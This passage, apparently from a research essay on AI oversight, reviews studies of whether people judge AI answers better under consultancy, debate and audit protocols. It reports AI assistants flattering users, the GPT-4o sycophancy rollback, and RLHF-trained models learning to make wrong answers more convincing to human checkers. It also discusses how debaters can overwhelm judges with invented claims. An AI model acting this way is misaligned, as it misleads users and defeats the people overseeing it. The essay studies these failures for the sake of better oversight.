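They overstate their rule when they claim that better models cannot help and that a generator's output is always weak evidence. Suppose a model that grades proofs accepts 90 per cent of correct ones and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. By Bayes' rule, its approval multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by nine, even though it examined only the text. How much its approval should count depends on its error rates and on whether anyone has measured them against a check that doesn't rely on another model.

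The label "observer" can also mislead. A query to a database of medical articles would count as an observer under this scheme, and it would return thirty statements that the drug prevents heart attacks. That result is an accurate observation of what the database contains. To treat it as an observation about the drug, a system would need to know where each statement came from and what, if anything, its author had measured.

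## Do people judge better under a verification protocol?

When no proof checker, test or experiment can settle a claim, a person usually verifies it. Most chatbots are already trained to give answers that people rate highly, and those people judge without any protocol.

### What human approval teaches a model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and traced this partly to human ratings. When people compared two answers, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which one they preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that endorsed a mistake above a correct one.

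In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on signals of human approval, then gave people a few minutes per question to check the answers. The training did not make the models more accurate, but it taught them to make wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

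On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. Trials with users before the release had looked good, though some of the company's testers felt something was slightly off.

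More recent evidence suggests that people still miss falsehoods when they give such ratings. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed political issues with AI systems or human persuaders. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Rewarding a model for how much people think they have learned would therefore do little to encourage accuracy.

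### Checking an answer after reading it

A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug reads one answer and decides whether to accept it. In this setup, which researchers call *open consultancy*, the model chooses which answer to argue for. Recchia and colleagues tested two simple ways to help people in this position.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first guessed alone, then talked to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read a short argument for each answer before the conversation.

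People working alone were right 55 per cent of the time. After the conversation, those who had not read the two arguments were right 69 per cent of the time and those who had read them 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's 75 per cent. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments did better than those who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

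They also read the 72 conversations after which a participant chose the right answer even though the model had originally been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. These methods would fail with a false belief that the model holds consistently, such as one it has learned from thousands of articles.

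The second experiment gave people much more time, with 106 British freelancers each working through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving final estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

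People were right 73 per cent of the time with the list and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so someone who accepted all its answers without reading them would have done at least as well as people who spent up to 16 hours on research.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, though their confidence rose less when the answers were wrong. Many participants who found no evidence against an answer took that as support for it. One wrote that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and here the belief came from the model.

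The list of research points came from the same model as the answer. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39 per cent of the points it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave, participants with the list did slightly worse than those without it. The second wave, whose participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, showed no such difference.

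Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. If a person knows 20 per cent of the answers and the model is right on 75 per cent of the rest, this strategy gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80 per cent, without anyone evaluating an argument. The gain disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

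Neither experiment included a debate of several rounds, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about stronger protocols.

### Debates with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested judges on questions about stories they could not read. The advisers could read the stories and show the judges passages from them. When people played the advisers, judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. When AI systems played them, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, which is not a reliable difference. The AI systems quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, often repeated quotations, and were much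 worse at defending a wrong answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies of three rounds each. The AI advisers had relevant sources and cited them. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

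Sceptics and mainstream judges each gained about seven points from debate, so starting out sceptical did not stop judges from improving. The groups differed more under consultancy. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9 per cent of consultancies but only 8.6 per cent of debates. Sceptics improved under both protocols, with no statistically clear advantage for debate.

The largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), assigned 507 people to five conditions. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in turns of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from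 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy.

This gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so the judges would have gained almost nine points on average by tossing coins for their final answers. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges ended up right, and 92 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 9 per cent of the time.

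A vote that gave more weight to confident judges was 65.3 per cent accurate after the debate, up from 45.8 per cent before it. Letting people discuss a debate among themselves did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Confidence was a useful signal, since 75 per cent of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident.

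AI judges did not benefit in the same way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5. In panels of copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave way to the majority more often than those who were wrong. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, which supports the earlier warning about judges that make the same errors.

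### What the judges could see and check

The final accuracies vary with the evidence the judge received:

| Experiment | What the judge could see | One assigned adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | Many passages from the story | 74% | 84% |
| Same study, AI advisers | Fewer passages, often repeated | 80% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments that cite sources | 60% | 70% |
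| Carro and colleagues | Arguments alone | 49% | 58% |

The questions and the judges also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of evidence. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a quoted passage settles part of a dispute, as a hospital record settled the dispute about heart attacks. If two advisers only make assertions, the judge has to decide which one sounds right.

Judges need more than access to evidence. Recchia's freelancers could search the whole web, but nobody told them which step of GPT-4's reasoning was wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judge's errors in a human consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent can point to what the adviser left out. This would explain why, in Recchia's first experiment, reading both arguments helped on exactly the questions the model got wrong.

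The experiments also used different baselines. An assigned adviser is right half of the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50 per cent. Recchia's participants were compared with a model that was right 75 per cent of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gives equal weight to judges' accuracy with right and wrong advisers, so always believing the adviser scores 50 per cent regardless of how many cases there are of each. A 50 per cent baseline is fair for testing whether judges can resist a wrong adviser, but beating it doesn't show that a protocol improves on a system that is usually right.

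In Rahman's study, judges ended up right in about 84 per cent of consultancies when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. When advisers argued for the truth half the time, consultancy did much worse than debate. If they had done so in 75 per cent of sessions and judges had reacted in the same way, judges would have been right in roughly 72 per cent of consultancies (0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.37), slightly more than the 70 per cent for debate. Judges who accepted every adviser's answer would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

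### Letting a model challenge an expert

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol in which the person gives the first verdict and the model objects. The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Among these they hid some claims whose correctness they already knew, mostly sentences into which they had inserted an error. The specialists had chosen reports they felt confident about, but they judged only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly.

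In the *audit-then-score* protocol, the specialists' verdicts are provisional. An AI agent checks the same claims, and where it disagrees with the current verdict, it must submit a different one with evidence. The specialist compares the two cases and changes the verdict only if the agent's case is stronger. Another agent then challenges the resulting verdicts. Each round used a stronger agent, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4 per cent after the first round, 85.3 after the second and 90.9 after the third.

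The figures for a single round show how specialists used the challenges:

| Verdicts before the audit | Share of hidden claims | Share on which the specialist was right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | 0% |

The agent alone was right on about 73 per cent of the claims and the specialist alone on 61 per cent, but together they reached 80. Unlike Recchia's participants, the specialists did better than they would have by always accepting the agent's verdict. They had more expertise, had committed to a verdict before reading the agent's, and did not know how accurate the agent was. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

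When the specialist and the agent were both wrong, nothing changed, because the protocol relies on disagreement and gives the specialist no reason to revisit an error that the agent shares. The standard of truth has the same limit. A claim counts as supported if a source backs it and no equally credible source contradicts it, so a false belief that all the sources share would pass.

The rise to 90.9 per cent may overstate the benefit. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have been right 84 per cent of the time, and anything that made the specialists more suspicious would have raised their score. The specialists also returned to disputed claims several times. Huang and colleagues report no group that reconsidered its verdicts without an agent's help, so some of the rise may have come from reconsideration alone.

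The first verdicts took about two-thirds of the specialists' time, and the three audits together took the rest. Auditing a random half of the disputes in each round still brought accuracy to 85.3 per cent by the end.

### Judges who read persuasive arguments

In most of these protocols, a person reads arguments written by an AI system, which may be more persuasive than any person. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

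On a 100-point scale, AI systems moved people's agreement with a political position 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them reduced the AI's lead over them but did not eliminate it.

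Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They answered almost at once with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made an AI system write at human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

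These experiments measured political attitudes and donations. The participants did not have to find out what was true, and nobody argued the other side. The results therefore don't show how often an AI system would mislead a careful judge. They do suggest that consultancy is dangerous, because the judge hears only one persuasive adviser and may be unable to tell its false claims from its true ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

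Debate gives both sides the same persuasive ability, so the effects of persuasion could cancel out. But debate relies on refuting a lie being easier than telling one, and a judge who is influenced by the number of claims may favour the liar. A debater can invent ten studies of the drug in the time its opponent needs to explain what is wrong with one. Word limits like those in Carro's experiment reduce this advantage, as does a rule that a debate must narrow to a single step.

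Another safeguard is to make acceptance independent of how convincing the argument is. A physician who compares a quoted death rate with the trial report is harder to sway than one who reads an essay about the trial. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol in which a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks. The guarantee depends on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person performs the check incorrectly, and both rates have to be measured for each use.

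Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading does little to help a protocol in which the judge rules immediately and training rewards whatever won.

### A comparison with simple deference

A protocol is worth using only if it beats accepting whatever the system answers. For a question with two possible answers, let q be the share of the system's answers that are right, c the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of its right answers that the judge rejects by mistake. The judge's accuracy is then

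q(1 − f) + (1 − q)c,

which is higher than q only if c/f is greater than q/(1 − q).

If the system is right 75 per cent of the time, the judge's rate of catching errors must be more than three times the rate of false alarms to improve accuracy. The ratio must be more than 19 if the system is right 95 per cent of the time, and more than 99 if it is right 99 per cent of the time. In the single round of audits above, the specialists caught 49 per cent of the agent's errors and rejected 8 per cent of its correct verdicts. That improved on the agent, which was right 73 per cent of the time. At the same rates, the specialists would have reduced the accuracy of an agent that was right more than about 86 per cent of the time.

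Accurate systems can still be worth checking. A missed error about a drug may do far more harm than a false alarm, and a rejected answer can go to a further test instead of being replaced by the judge's own opinion. If studies report c and f separately, readers can work out whether a protocol would help with a better system than the one in the experiment.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a suitable format for such a test, in which one model defends its own answer and a critic challenges it. The version without the critic is not handicapped, because the model doesn't have to argue for falsehoods. AI critics help people find real flaws but sometimes invent others, so adding a critic can raise f as well as c.

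To settle the matter, researchers could use clinical trials that had finished but not yet published their results, so that neither the judges nor the models could know the answers. Physicians would predict whether each drug had worked, and write down their predictions before receiving any help. The researchers would then divide them at random into four groups with equal time:

- physicians who study the earlier evidence alone
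- physicians who also read a model's own answer and its best argument, from a model trained to persuade
- physicians who read the same answer and a critic's challenge to it
- physicians who read the answer and the challenge in short turns, with every cited document open to them.

The researchers could measure the accuracy of simple deference without participants, by counting how often the model was right. The experiment would need about 1,100 independent judgements per group to distinguish 75 per cent accuracy from 80 per cent reliably, and more if the same physicians judged many trials. The researchers would have to repeat it with more accurate models, because the required ratio of c to f rises with q.

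The most informative trials would be those whose results contradicted what most physicians had predicted. If the critic improved accuracy on these trials, the protocol would be correcting a shared false belief before the results were known. If it improved accuracy only on the other trials, the protocol would be helping physicians apply what they already believed.
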